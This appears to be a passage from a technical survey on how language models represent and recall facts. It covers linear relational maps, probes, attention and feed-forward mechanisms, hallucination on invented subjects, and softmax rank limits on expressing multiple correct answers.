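For relations between word forms, the matrix accounts for nearly all of the map's accuracy, and purely additive operations fail. For other relations, the offset b matters more. In Llama 7B, the full map gave an object's correct colour 70% of the time, the matrix alone 19%, and adding b directly to the subject's vector 45%. An ordinary translation showed the same pattern as adding b.

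These results go against the earlier prediction that affine maps should beat translations most where very different subjects share an object. Very different things can share a colour, yet addition works fairly well for colours, perhaps for the same reason that it could work for official languages. A banana's vector may already make "yellow" more likely than the other colours. For plurals, the answer depends on the exact subject word, so the matrix has to carry that word's identity from the middle layer to the output.

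Some of the success with word forms may be copying. For nouns ending in "-ness", the matrix produced the full form 7 times and only the stem 35 times. A stem can count as a match if it is the noun's first token, even though the map hasn't added the ending. But for plurals, the matrix produced the full correct form in all 42 cases that Xia and Kalita counted, including "children" for "child". The pattern also varied less across languages than one might expect. In German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone reached 56% on plurals and the full map reached 68%.

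### Relations or properties?

A map fitted to "city in country" might represent that relation, or it might extract the country from whatever vector it receives. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, investigated this by looking at many maps together. In GPT-J, each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, and 47 of them have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with matrices that share most of their parts:

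Wᵣ = Q(c₁G₁ + … + cₖGₖ)Pᵀ

P reduces the subject's vector to a few coordinates, the small matrices G₁ to Gₖ act on those coordinates, and Q expands the result back to full size. All relations share these parts, and only the weights c₁ to cₖ differ. Another shared matrix maps the model's own vector for the relation to these weights. With 50 coordinates and 30 small matrices, which are within the range of sizes tested, the whole collection has about 607,000 parameters, and no relation's matrix can have rank above 50.

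Versions of the shared matrices with under a million parameters outperformed the 47 Jacobian maps, which scored 41%. That score is lower than the 59% Hernandez and colleagues found for facts the model knew, possibly because Christ and colleagues measured faithfulness against the true answer. But the shared matrices learned from the correct answers and were scored here on facts from their training, while the Jacobian maps used eight examples each. The result shows that a small set of shared parts can perform the same task, but not that the original 47 matrices can be shrunk without loss.

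In a stricter test, which used new subjects and an extended set of 79 relations, the shared matrices averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. They did better than that guess on 49 relations, equally well on 8 and worse on 22. The improvement is real but modest, which suggests that much of what the compressed maps contain is the typical answer.

To find out why the maps share so much, Christ and colleagues applied each relation's Jacobian map to the subjects of every other relation. Most of the original 47 maps worked best on their own relation and poorly on others, but some were interchangeable. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a character trait and a university degree all scored around 65% on one another's subjects, and the occupation map did better on character traits than the character trait map did. In the extended set,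 maps that extract a country from a landmark, a city or a dish formed a group, as did maps for the antonyms of different kinds of words. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "brightest" begins with the same token as "bright" rather than because the relations are similar in meaning.

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of X", instead of representing particular relations. Their country relations support this, but they cover different kinds of subject, such as landmarks, cities and dishes, so one country extractor can serve them all. The hardest case, which they don't include, is two relations with different answers for the same subject. If someone was born in one country and died in another, a general "country of X" map would give the same result for both relations and get at least one wrong. The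 closest test in the extended set uses relations whose objects are years, including years of birth and death. Their maps did largely form a group, but scoring by first token can count two different years as the same.

The property reading also predicts which new relations the shared matrices can handle. When Christ and colleagues left 20 relations out of training, the system produced good maps only for those with a near-duplicate in the training set. For arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", it reached 96% on relations absent from training. Arithmetic relations form a regular series, whereas relations such as "country" and "CEO" have no intermediate cases between them.

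Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted the map to compute a single direction in the space of subject vectors for each object, such as "located in France". They then classified a city by the direction that matched its vector best. The classifications were correct 81% of the time in Llama 2 7B, compared with 73% for a standard linear classifier trained on the same vectors. They also used the directions to edit the model's output. To make the model place London in France, for example, they would subtract the "located in England" direction from London's vector and add the "located in France" direction at every layer. Such edits made the new object more probable than the old one in 78% of cases. The method requires several subjects to share a property, so they excluded one-to-one relations like capitals, where a direction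 for "has the capital Paris" would have no second country to test it on.

### Sentences, layers and paraphrases

Jacobian maps are slow to compute and rely on a handful of examples. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, presented at the conference ICML, trained a linear probe on thousands of sentences instead. It tests a definition from *All or None* (2024), which concerns the model's probabilities and not only its top answer. For a question with a fixed set of possible answers, each answer y gets a vector w and a number b such that

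p(y | sentence and question) = softmax(w·f + b)

where f is the model's vector for the sentence alone. The probe learns w and b by minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. It doesn't need the correct answers, only the model's own.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 of 32. F1 combines false positives and false negatives into a score between 0 and 1. The last column comes from probes trained on vectors that Valer and colleagues shuffled among the sentences.

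| Question about the sentence | Possible answers | F1 against the model's answers | KL divergence | F1 with shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which language is it in? | 20 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Is it past, present or future? | 3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Is it fact or opinion? | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Is it true? | 2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The question about opinions is the most informative because Llama answers it poorly. Llama's F1 against the correct labels is only 0.63, slightly below the score from always choosing the more common label, but the probe predicts Llama's answers with an F1 of 0.88. The probe therefore captures Llama's answers, including the mistakes, which is evidence for the prediction claim as well as the decoding claim. It doesn't establish control, since Valer and colleagues never changed the vectors.

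The smaller Gemma 2 2B was less linear. Its F1 was 0.90 for truth but 0.62 for language, with a KL divergence of 2.19. Its answers about opinions hardly varied from sentence to sentence, so they are trivial to fit and can't be used to tell how the model represents the relation.

In Llama, language and tense were already linear in early layers, while truth and opinion were most linear in the middle layers. Asking Llama in Italian instead of English which language a sentence was in lowered the F1 from 0.98 to 0.90, while asking in Chinese made almost no difference. Replacing "true or false" with "valid or invalid" or "yes or no" barely changed Llama's results at any layer but noticeably changed Gemma's in the early layers.

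Valer and colleagues also tried Jacobian maps on the same four questions, but these came close to the probe only for truth. The team concludes that the Jacobian method misses linear structure, although it also used a different prompt and only five examples. The method's failures on other relations may also be partly due to poor estimation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), which uses larger probes, also finds objects linearly encoded in subject vectors. But the four questions each have at most 20 possible answers, and affine maps do best on such relations, so the probe's success does not show that a better method would find a map for CEOs.

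### Made-up answers about unknown subjects

An affine map returns a result for any vector, including one for a subject the model has never encountered. Lu and colleagues suspected that this makes models more likely to invent answers for relations that an affine map fits well. They made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four instruction-tuned models about them. The right response is to decline, so any specific answer counts as a hallucination. For example, a model asked for the country of "Tedoso Hall" answered "United States".

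They measured linearity separately, on real facts. After fitting an affine map to three quarters of a relation's subjects, they checked how much closer in direction its output was to the object's vector than the subject's vector had been. This measure agrees well with faithfulness, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. It also predicted hallucination:

| Model | Average hallucination rate | Correlation with linearity |
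|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 0.60 |

A further check on a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters found a correlation of 0.58. For real subjects, the models gave nearly 14,000 answers that differed from the recorded one, and 81% of these were still of the right kind, such as a real country for a landmark. This share was higher for more linear relations (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82).

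The formula βWs + b suggests how this could happen. If βWs adds little for an unfamiliar name, the result stays close to b, which favours the relation's typical answers, so the default country would be "United States". There is no typical answer for CEOs. But Lu and colleagues never applied their maps to the invented subjects, so they have not tested whether the maps would produce the same answers as the models.

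A simpler explanation is that models guess more readily when a relation has few plausible answers, and such relations also tend to have good maps. Lu and colleagues controlled for this in six ways. Linearity remained a significant predictor with five of the controls, but not with the effective number of objects, which gives rare objects less weight (p = 0.09). The matrix may not be essential, since a linearity score based on translation alone gave correlations of 0.57 to 0.81.

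Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the instructions. In the main experiment, the models were told to answer "with a single short phrase", which discourages them from explaining that they don't know. Without that instruction, Llama's hallucination rate fell to 0.1%. When the instructions explicitly allowed "I don't know", Gemma and Qwen stopped inventing answers and Mistral invented them only 4% of the time, which left too few hallucinations to compare across relations.

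## Relations as selectors of attributes stored with the subject

An affine relation map can succeed for two reasons. The matrix may compute the object from the subject, much as a spelling rule turns "code" into "coding". Or the subject's vector may already contain the object, along with many other facts about the subject, and the matrix only has to read out the right part. In that case the relation works as a selector, and "capital" picks Warsaw out of the facts stored in the Poland vector.

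### One block per relation

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues formalize this idea in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. Their task has N subjects and R relations. Each relation assigns each subject a different object, and all relations use the same N objects, so Paris can be one person's birthplace and another's place of death.

Every object gets a code of 6·log N numbers, each +1 or −1 (logarithms are to base 2). The dot product of a code with itself is 6·log N. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that some choice of codes keeps the dot product of any two different ones at or below 4.5·log N, so the output layer can tell them apart. The subject's embedding, which is its input vector, stacks the codes of all its answers:

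s = [code of answer 1 | code of answer 2 | … | code of answer R | 0]

The embedding of relation j is zero everywhere except in the last coordinate, which is j. Attention adds the two, which puts j after the blocks. A small feed-forward network then computes g = 2|j − k| for each block k and replaces every number x in that block with

max(0, x − g) − max(0, −x − g)

For block j, g is 0 and the result is x. For every other block, g is at least 2, and since x is 1 or −1, both terms are zero. The blocks therefore sum to the code of answer j.

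The vectors have 6R·log N + 1 coordinates. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153 coordinates. Doubling the number of subjects adds only six coordinates per relation.

Suppose Ann was born in Paris and died in Rome, while Bea was born in Rome and died in Paris. With only two cities, one number is enough to encode each, so let Paris be 1 and Rome −1. Let "born in" be relation 1 and "died in" relation 2. Ann's vector is then (1, −1, 0) and Bea's is (−1, 1, 0).

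| Question | Sum of subject and relation | Block 1 after the gate | Block 2 after the gate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, born in | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | Paris |
| Ann, died in | (1, −1, 2) | 0 | −1 | Rome |
| Bea, born in | (−1, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 | Rome |
| Bea, died in | (−1, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 | Paris |

No vector added just before the output can get all four of these facts right. Here the model also adds a fixed vector for the relation, but the gate then changes the sum in a way that depends on j.

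The gate matters because the two relations share their objects. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that addition alone is enough if every fact has its own object. The subject can then be (v, 0), the relation (0, u) and the object their sum, (v, u), which is an exact translation and needs only 6·log(NR) coordinates.

Attention can also select the attribute. Another version of the construction has one attention head per relation and no feed-forward network. Head j attends to the subject only when the question is about relation j, and it copies only block j.

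### Replacing all the facts in a trained network

To see whether training produces such a structure, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, 128 coordinates were enough for perfect recall, about a ninth of what the construction uses. That is too few to give each relation a separate block as the construction does, so the answers must share coordinates in the trained vectors. Still, one linear map per relation recovered nearly all the answers from the subjects' embeddings, including for subjects not used to fit the map. Because the facts were random, these answers could not have been inferred from similar subjects.

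As a control, the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values and trained only the rest of the network. The network then needed 512 coordinates for 16 relations, and the linear maps did no better than chance on the embeddings.

In their transfer test, they froze a trained network and replaced every fact with a new random one. For each subject, they used the linear maps to calculate an embedding from which the maps would read the new answers. The frozen network answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, while the control network's accuracy was near chance. A network that had stored the old facts in its feed-forward weights could not have passed this test, so the trained network must have learned a general way of reading answers out of embeddings.

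When networks had too few coordinates (24 to 48 for 16 relations), 78–84% of their wrong answers were right for the same subject but a different relation, as if the model had given Ann's birthplace when asked where she died. The rate expected by chance is 0.37%. At similar accuracy, such answers made up 84% of these networks' mistakes, compared with 39% for the control networks.

### Probes of pretrained models

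Real names usually span several tokens, so a language model can't keep a person's facts in one input embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore looked for these facts in the subject representation at each layer of five pretrained models with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained an affine probe to map the subject representation to the output layer's vector for the first token of the answer. They tested the probe on new subjects by ranking the correct token against the whole vocabulary. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank), averaged over the five models.

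| Subjects | Relations | Input embeddings | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 9 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 8 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Films | 12 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The middle columns show that much of the 0.69 is available before the first layer, since a person's name alone often reveals gender and likely country. The model's processing adds the other 0.25. Films score lowest, perhaps because relations such as director and screenwriter have many possible objects, which also makes affine maps less faithful.

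The probes ranked the right token first for 53–55% of subjects in three models on a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, limited to those each model could recall. Always choosing the most common answer scored 14–18%.

These results show that many answers are linearly decodable from the subject's vector, but not that the model uses them in this form. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. If relations act as selectors, the subject's vector must contain the answers before the model uses the relation. But some of their prompts mentioned the relation before the subject, as in "The century in which x was born", so the model could already have used the relation when it built the subject's vector.

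### Lookup in feed-forward weights

An older account places the facts in the feed-forward layers. In its simplest form, such a layer computes

output = Σᵢ max(0, kᵢ·x) vᵢ

Each neuron i has a key kᵢ, which determines which inputs activate the neuron, and a value vᵢ, which the neuron adds to the output. If a key matches only the combination of Ann and "died in", its value can be the vector for Rome. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) builds on this view and assumes that a fact has the same set of neurons in a direct question and in a reasoning problem. It uses their activity as a sign that the model is recalling the fact.

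A lookup with one neuron per fact needs N·R neurons, or 65,536 for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. The width of the selector's network grows only with R·log N. But the selector doesn't save much storage, because the facts are stored in the embeddings instead, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe the total parameter counts as similar. A new fact has to go into the feed-forward weights for a lookup, but into the subject's vector for a selector.

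*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) argues that the lookup view suffices for disjoint facts, and that structured embeddings seem necessary only when facts depend on one another. Ravfogel and colleagues used random facts in their experiments, but the facts overlapped, since every subject and every object occurred in several of them.

A large model may well do both. Geva and colleagues found that early feed-forward layers add much of the information about a subject to its vector. This step could be a lookup by subject alone, with the relation selecting from the result later.

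Some feed-forward neurons depend more on the relation than on the subject. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked the neurons of Llama 2 by how well their activity distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about others. For each of 12 relations, they switched off the top 3,000 neurons, about 0.4% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model. For most relations, accuracy fell clearly even on facts about subjects not used to choose the neurons. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

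This loss on new subjects would be hard to explain if each fact had only its own neurons, but its size varied between relations. Switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on stars and their constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 were switched off. The relations "father" and "mother" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, perhaps because they also shared many subjects. In the smaller model, answers about mothers improved when Liu and colleagues switched off the neurons of any of five other relations.

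The experiment does not show what the neurons do. They could recognize the words that express the relation, open a gate, or make typical objects of the relation more likely. Losing any of these functions would lower accuracy on new subjects.

### Separate votes for the subject and the relation

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai and colleagues describe a mechanism that needs no gate. Some parts of the model raise the scores of tokens that fit the subject, and others raise the scores of tokens that fit the relation. The right answer scores highest because it gets both increases. For the capital of Poland, the subject might raise "Warsaw", "Polish" and "Vistula", while the relation might raise "Warsaw", "Paris" and "Rome". If each increase is one point, "Warsaw" gets two points and the others get one.

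They split each attention head's effect on the output by the token it came from, mainly in Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and found four sources of votes:

- Subject heads read mostly from the subject, and keep voting for its attributes when the question is about something else. When asked which country Michael Jordan is from, one such head still favours "basketball".
- Relation heads read mostly from the relation's words and favour many objects of that relation, with almost no regard for the subject.
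- Mixed heads read from both.
- Feed-forward layers at the last token favour many objects of the relation, again regardless of the subject.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer model without feed-forward parts can recall facts in a similar way. One head adds up all attributes of the requested type, and another filters out those that don't belong to the subject.

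Pure voting fails for Ann because Paris and Rome both fit her, and both are places where people are born and die, so each city gets two votes whichever question is asked. Unequal votes don't help if the subject's votes ignore the relation and the relation's votes ignore the subject. The total then has the same form as a translation just before the output, and any votes that rank the cities correctly for both of Ann's questions rank them wrongly for at least one of Bea's.

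Chughtai and colleagues describe a slightly more complicated mechanism, in which the attention of subject heads sometimes depends on the relation, and mixed heads also pick up subject information that has spread to the relation's words. Either could help the model choose between two attributes of the same type. Their dataset was small and hand-written, and in larger models they found preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject. Voting probably explains part of recall, especially how a model arrives at the right type of answer, but something else has to separate attributes of the same type.

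### How the last token reads the subject

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) provide some of the best evidence for selection by attention. They studied facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the relation in a prompt had a much larger effect on which heads read from the subject than changing the year did.

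They then used one set of facts to pick the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and tested those heads on another set. Removing only what these heads read from the subject's last token changed 52–67% of answers that had been correct. Removing the same kind of contribution from randomly chosen heads, matched for contribution size, changed 8–12%.

This resembles the version of the construction with one head per relation, but it is also consistent with the relation acting as a transformation. Each head multiplies what it reads by its own matrix, so choosing a head also means choosing a matrix. The head selects an attribute if its matrix copies a part of the Poland vector that already represents Warsaw, but it transforms the subject if the matrix itself contains the link between Poland and Warsaw. Geva and colleagues found such links in the heads' matrices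 for a sizeable minority of extractions.

Unlike the relation, the year came before the subject in prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", so it could affect the subject's vector. When Niwa and colleagues replaced this vector with the one from a prompt about another year, the model became more likely to predict that year's club and less likely to predict the original one. The probabilities of clubs from the remaining years changed little. A general "year" vector estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Context can therefore change what the subject's vector contains before the relation selects from it.

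The year also affected the last token directly, through the feed-forward layers. Transferring only this direct signal between prompts accounted for 37–49% of the difference in the two clubs' scores, but at most 1% when the researchers held the feed-forward outputs fixed. The share of the combined effect that came through the subject varied by relation, from 64–75% for political and other positions to 20–46% for sports teams.

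Popovič and Färber found that most information about the relation reaches the last token from outside the subject. Their classifiers were right about 90% of the time when given everything the heads added to the last token, but only about 65% of the time when given just what each head had read at the subject's last token. In a harder test with 16 relations, the classifiers also did worse on relations with many possible objects.

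The model has information about the subject early, but that information doesn't control the answer until it reaches the last token. Agarwal calls this delay "deferred commitment". When Agarwal swapped last-token vectors between prompts at the best middle layer, the relation alone transferred in 79–86% of cases, and the other prompt's answer in at most 11%. In late layers, replacing the last token's vector changed 88–97% of answers, while replacing the vector at the subject's token changed only 2–4%, because the subject information had already reached the last token.

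A selector would produce this order of events, but so would a transformation that can't start until its input is available. Agarwal's prompts included plurals and past tenses as well as capitals, and the plurals and past tenses look more like transformations.

### Facts stated in the prompt

A model can't have stored a fact with the subject during training if the prompt has only just made it up. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and then asked what one of the people eats. After the question, the last token's vector was approximately

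x ≈ c + aₚ

where c depends on the list and aₚ only on the position p of the relevant fact. The position counts facts and not names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact, and in 96–99% of such cases the vector was closer to the one for second facts.

The difference a₂ − a₁ therefore leads from the first fact to the second in any list. Zhou estimated such differences from lists of four facts and added them to the last token's vector in other lists with new names and foods. Qwen 2.5 7B then gave the answer from the intended position 84.1% of the time, Gemma 3 4B 53.9% and Llama 3.1 8B 36.2%. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced that answer. When the facts were in short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between them, the rates fell to 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%, respectively.

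The added vector selects information by address and contains neither the answer nor the relation. A vector estimated from sentences with "eats" worked almost as well for five other relations once Zhou had adjusted its length. The vector also cannot be a translation from one answer to another, because no fixed offset leads both from "apple" to "pear" and from "buckwheat" to "amaranth". A relation vector's success on new subjects therefore does not by itself prove that it maps subjects to objects.

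The method stops working once the model has retrieved the answer. In Gemma, success in one set of tests fell from 44.3% at layer 22 to zero at layer 23. From about that depth, copying the whole vector from another list increasingly carried over that list's answer.

### Telling a selector from a transformation

A good affine map is consistent with both explanations. For a single relation, the gated network is exactly linear in the subject's vector. For "died in", it multiplies Ann's vector (1, −1, 0) by the matrix (0, 1, 0) and gets −1, which stands for Rome. The maps that Hernandez and colleagues derived would therefore describe this selector exactly. Function vectors, relation-specific neurons and the order in which relation and subject reach the last token are also consistent with both explanations, because either mechanism needs a representation of the relation that works with new subjects.

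Other observations could separate them:

| Observation | If the relation selects | If the relation transforms |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector under a neutral prompt | already contains the answer | need not contain it |
| Subject the model has never encountered | nothing to select, so a default or a guess | the rule still gives the right answer |
| Typical error | another attribute of the same subject | an object close to the right one |
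| Question with two steps | needs a second lookup or stored two-step answers | applies one operation after the other |

The evidence in the first two rows suggests that the answer depends on the relation. For facts about people and places, affine maps work best when the answer is already prominent under a neutral prompt, and models asked about invented landmarks give default answers like "United States". Both results favour the view that the relation selects an attribute stored with the subject. Word forms and arithmetic look more like transformations. A model is unlikely to store the result of "plus 6" with every number, and the shared matrices that Christ and colleagues trained worked on arithmetic relations that were not in the training data.

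Errors are harder to interpret. If large models failed like the undersized networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, they would often answer with an attribute of the wrong type, such as a year instead of a country. But most of the wrong answers Lu and colleagues collected about real subjects were of the right type. That could mean there is no selector, or that votes from the relation exclude the other types. Mistakes that confuse two attributes of the same type, such as birthplace and place of death, would be more informative.

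Two-step questions are the hardest for a selector. To find the mother of Ann's husband, a selector can read the husband's code from Ann's vector, but that code doesn't include his own facts. Ravfogel and colleagues show two ways to answer such questions in a single pass. The subject's vector can store the answer to every chain of relations, which takes 256 blocks for 16 relations and two steps, or the model can use a feed-forward lookup with a width proportional to N·R. If the model instead writes down the husband's name first, it can read his embedding and select again. Their small networks answered questions of up to four steps almost perfectly when they wrote out the intermediate answers, and did much worse when they didn't. A transformation whose output is in the same space as its input avoids this problem because another transformation can be applied to the result, as the matrix products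 in Kim and colleagues' family models illustrate.

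## Questions with several correct answers

A language model asked for a city in Poland can correctly answer "Warsaw", "Kraków" or "Wrocław", but it predicts the next token from a single final vector. The proof that translation forces a subject's correct objects close together doesn't directly apply here, because the output layer scores tokens by dot products rather than distances. A weaker limit still applies and depends on the number of coordinates in the vector.

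### Sets that one vector cannot express

Suppose the final vector x has only two coordinates and four cities have the output vectors Warsaw (1, 0), Kraków (0, 1), Wrocław (−1, 0) and Gdańsk (0, −1). For x = (5, 5), Warsaw and Kraków both score 5 and the other two score −5. The four output vectors form the corners of a square, and other choices of x can put any one city first or tie any two neighbouring cities for first.

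No x can give Warsaw and Wrocław the two highest scores. Their output vectors sum to zero, so their scores do too, and the same is true of Kraków and Gdańsk. If Warsaw and Wrocław both scored higher than the other two cities, their total would also be higher, but both totals are zero. The same argument rules out Kraków and Gdańsk as the top two, so two of the six possible pairs can never rank first.

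Rearranging the cities creates a different problem. If Gdańsk lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, every pair becomes possible, but Gdańsk can never come first, because its score is a weighted average of theirs. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched 150 public models for tokens that can never come first for this reason. They found some in 13 models, and all were very infrequent. With a third coordinate, the four cities can form a tetrahedron, which makes every set of them possible.

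Extra coordinates don't help, however, when four output vectors form a parallelogram. Chang and McCallum (2022) point out in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* that if king + woman = queen + man, no final vector can rank both "king" and "woman" above both "queen" and "man", however many coordinates it has. Exact relation offsets would create many such parallelograms. If Warsaw − Poland equalled Paris − France, then Warsaw + France would equal Paris + Poland, and no final vector could rank both "Warsaw" and "France" above both "Paris" and "Poland".

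Real parallelograms are only approximate, so "king" and "woman" can both score slightly higher than "queen" and "man". In Chang and McCallum's example, the sums "king" + "woman" and "queen" + "man" differ by a vector of length 0.01, and the final vector has length 20. The two pairs' total scores can then differ by at most 0.2, so "king" and "woman" cannot both lead the other two words by more than 0.1. A lead of 0.1 makes a word only about 11% more likely. They illustrate the effect with a sentence about a jester who must bow first to either a woman or a king. The sentence names both answers, so the model doesn't have to recall them, but GPT-2 gives "king" 70%, "queen" 15% and "woman" 5%.

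### The rank limit

The general limit follows from the shape of the output layer. Put the final vectors for many prompts in the rows of a matrix X and the output vectors of all tokens in the rows of a matrix U. The table of scores is then

Z = XUᵀ

X has d columns, one per coordinate, so Z has rank at most d. Softmax turns scores into log-probabilities by subtracting one number from every score in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) concludes that if the table of true log-probabilities has rank above d + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one prompt.

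The same reasoning applies to sets of answers. Let Y be a table with a 1 wherever a token is a correct answer to a prompt and a 0 elsewhere. Suppose that the model gives all correct answers to prompt i the same score aᵢ and all other tokens the same lower score cᵢ. Then for every token o

Zᵢₒ − cᵢ = (aᵢ − cᵢ)Yᵢₒ

The left side has rank at most d + 1. The right side has the same rank as Y, because multiplying rows by nonzero numbers doesn't change the rank. Y therefore has rank at most d + 1. For the six pairs of Polish cities, Y has rank 4, so equal scores require at least three coordinates.

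Ranking the correct answers first can take far fewer coordinates than making them equally likely. If 100 countries each have their own cities, Y has rank 100 and equal scores require d to be at least 99. An affine relation map would need a matrix W of rank 98 or more, since the added vector b can add one to the rank. Yet two coordinates are enough to rank each country's cities first. If all the cities lie on a circle, with each country's cities next to one another, a straight line can cut off any country's arc. A final vector at right angles to that line, pointing towards the arc, scores that country's cities above all others, though cities in the middle of the arc score higher than those at its ends.

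### Bounds and a remedy from link prediction

Link prediction, the task of finding missing facts in a knowledge graph, has the same problem on a larger scale because a graph can have millions of entities. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026) derive the minimum number of coordinates for every method that scores objects by a dot product. These methods include RESCAL, DistMult, ComplEx and most neural methods, but not TransE or RotatE. In the table, n is the number of entities, and Y has a row for each pair of subject and relation.

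| Requirement | To handle every possible graph | To handle one given graph |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correct objects above all others | n − 1 | sign rank of Y, minus 1 |
| Score correct objects above zero and others below | n | sign rank of Y |
| Give all correct objects one score and all others a lower one | n − 1 | rank of Y, minus 1 |

The sign rank is the lowest rank of any table that is positive where Y is 1 and negative where Y is 0. It is usually much smaller than the rank, as with the cities on the circle, but computing it is generally infeasible. Badreddine and colleagues therefore use an older construction to find a number of coordinates that is always enough. Number the objects and give object t the vector (1, t, t², t³, …). A question's vector then lists the coefficients of a polynomial, and an object's score is the polynomial's value at t. If objects 2 and 4 out of five are correct,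 the polynomial

−(t − 1.5)(t − 2.5)(t − 3.5)(t − 4.5)

gives the five objects scores of −6.6, 0.9, −0.6, 0.9 and −6.6. Each correct object needs at most two roots, one on either side, so a graph with up to c objects per question needs at most 2c + 1 coordinates, however many entities it has. In FB15k-237, a version of FB15k without inverse relations, one question has 4,364 correct objects, which gives 8,729 coordinates. Numbering the entities so that correct objects tend to be neighbours reduces this to 1,185.

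To get around the limit without using more coordinates, Badreddine and colleagues adapted the mixture of softmaxes, which *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* had introduced for language models. It computes K vectors f₁ to f_K from the final vector, turns each into a probability distribution, and takes a weighted average:

P(o) = π₁ softmax(Uf₁)ₒ + … + π_K softmax(Uf_K)ₒ

Averaging probabilities instead of scores removes the rank limit, because the logarithm of a sum is not linear. For the four cities on the square, suppose one component is (5, 0) and the other is (−5, 0). If the two are weighted equally, Warsaw and Wrocław get 49.3% each and the other two cities get 0.7% each.

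Badreddine and colleagues compared several methods with and without a mixture of four softmaxes. Each gain in the table is the change in mean 1/rank, averaged over the methods. The last three datasets are biomedical graphs.

| Dataset | Entities | Sufficient coordinates, with good numbering | Gain with 200 coordinates | Gain with 1,000 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 1,185 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
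| Hetionet | 45,158 | 7,105 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 6,051 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 8,471 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

The gains are larger on the big, dense graphs, as the theory predicts, but the rank limit explains only part of them. On ogbl-biokg with 1,000 coordinates, DistMult improved from 0.801 to 0.837. A version with the mixture's extra layers but only one softmax, which still has the rank limit, reached 0.821, so more than half of the improvement came from the extra layers. The gains on the large graphs also grew with the number of coordinates, which is odd because more coordinates should make the limit less severe. The mixture adds few parameters when there are many entities, but on openbiolink it made each training step 1.7 to 2.8 times slower.

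### The limit at the size of real language models

*CSV-Decode* (2025) reports that language models typically have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and vectors of only 4,096 to 8,192 coordinates, so they cannot express every distribution over their vocabulary. But a factual question usually has only a few correct answers, and with the polynomial construction, seven coordinates are enough to rank any three tokens above all others in a vocabulary of any size.

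The difficulty is making the lead large enough. A correct token needs a lead of ln 100,000, or about 11.5, over 100,000 equally scored wrong tokens just to get half of the probability. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, study the margin, which is half the gap between correct and incorrect items when all vectors have length 1. For three answers out of 100,000, the construction guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻³², which is too small to be useful in practice. The best possible margin for sets of k items is about 1/(2√k). They prove that getting close to it requires a number of coordinates proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of items, so the number of coordinates needed grows only slowly with the vocabulary.

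Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, report that with a margin of 0.1, a model needs at least 10 coordinates to express every possible set of two out of 100,000 items, 42 for sets of ten, 329 for sets of a hundred and 2,334 for sets of a thousand. Training needs more in practice. When they optimized the vectors directly for all pairs out of 100 items, they needed more than 18 coordinates, although the minimum is 4. Extrapolating from such small cases, they estimate that 1,024 coordinates can handle all pairs out of about 4 million items, far more than any vocabulary contains. Bangachev and colleagues found that a different loss succeeds with far fewer coordinates, so part of the gap comes from the training method.
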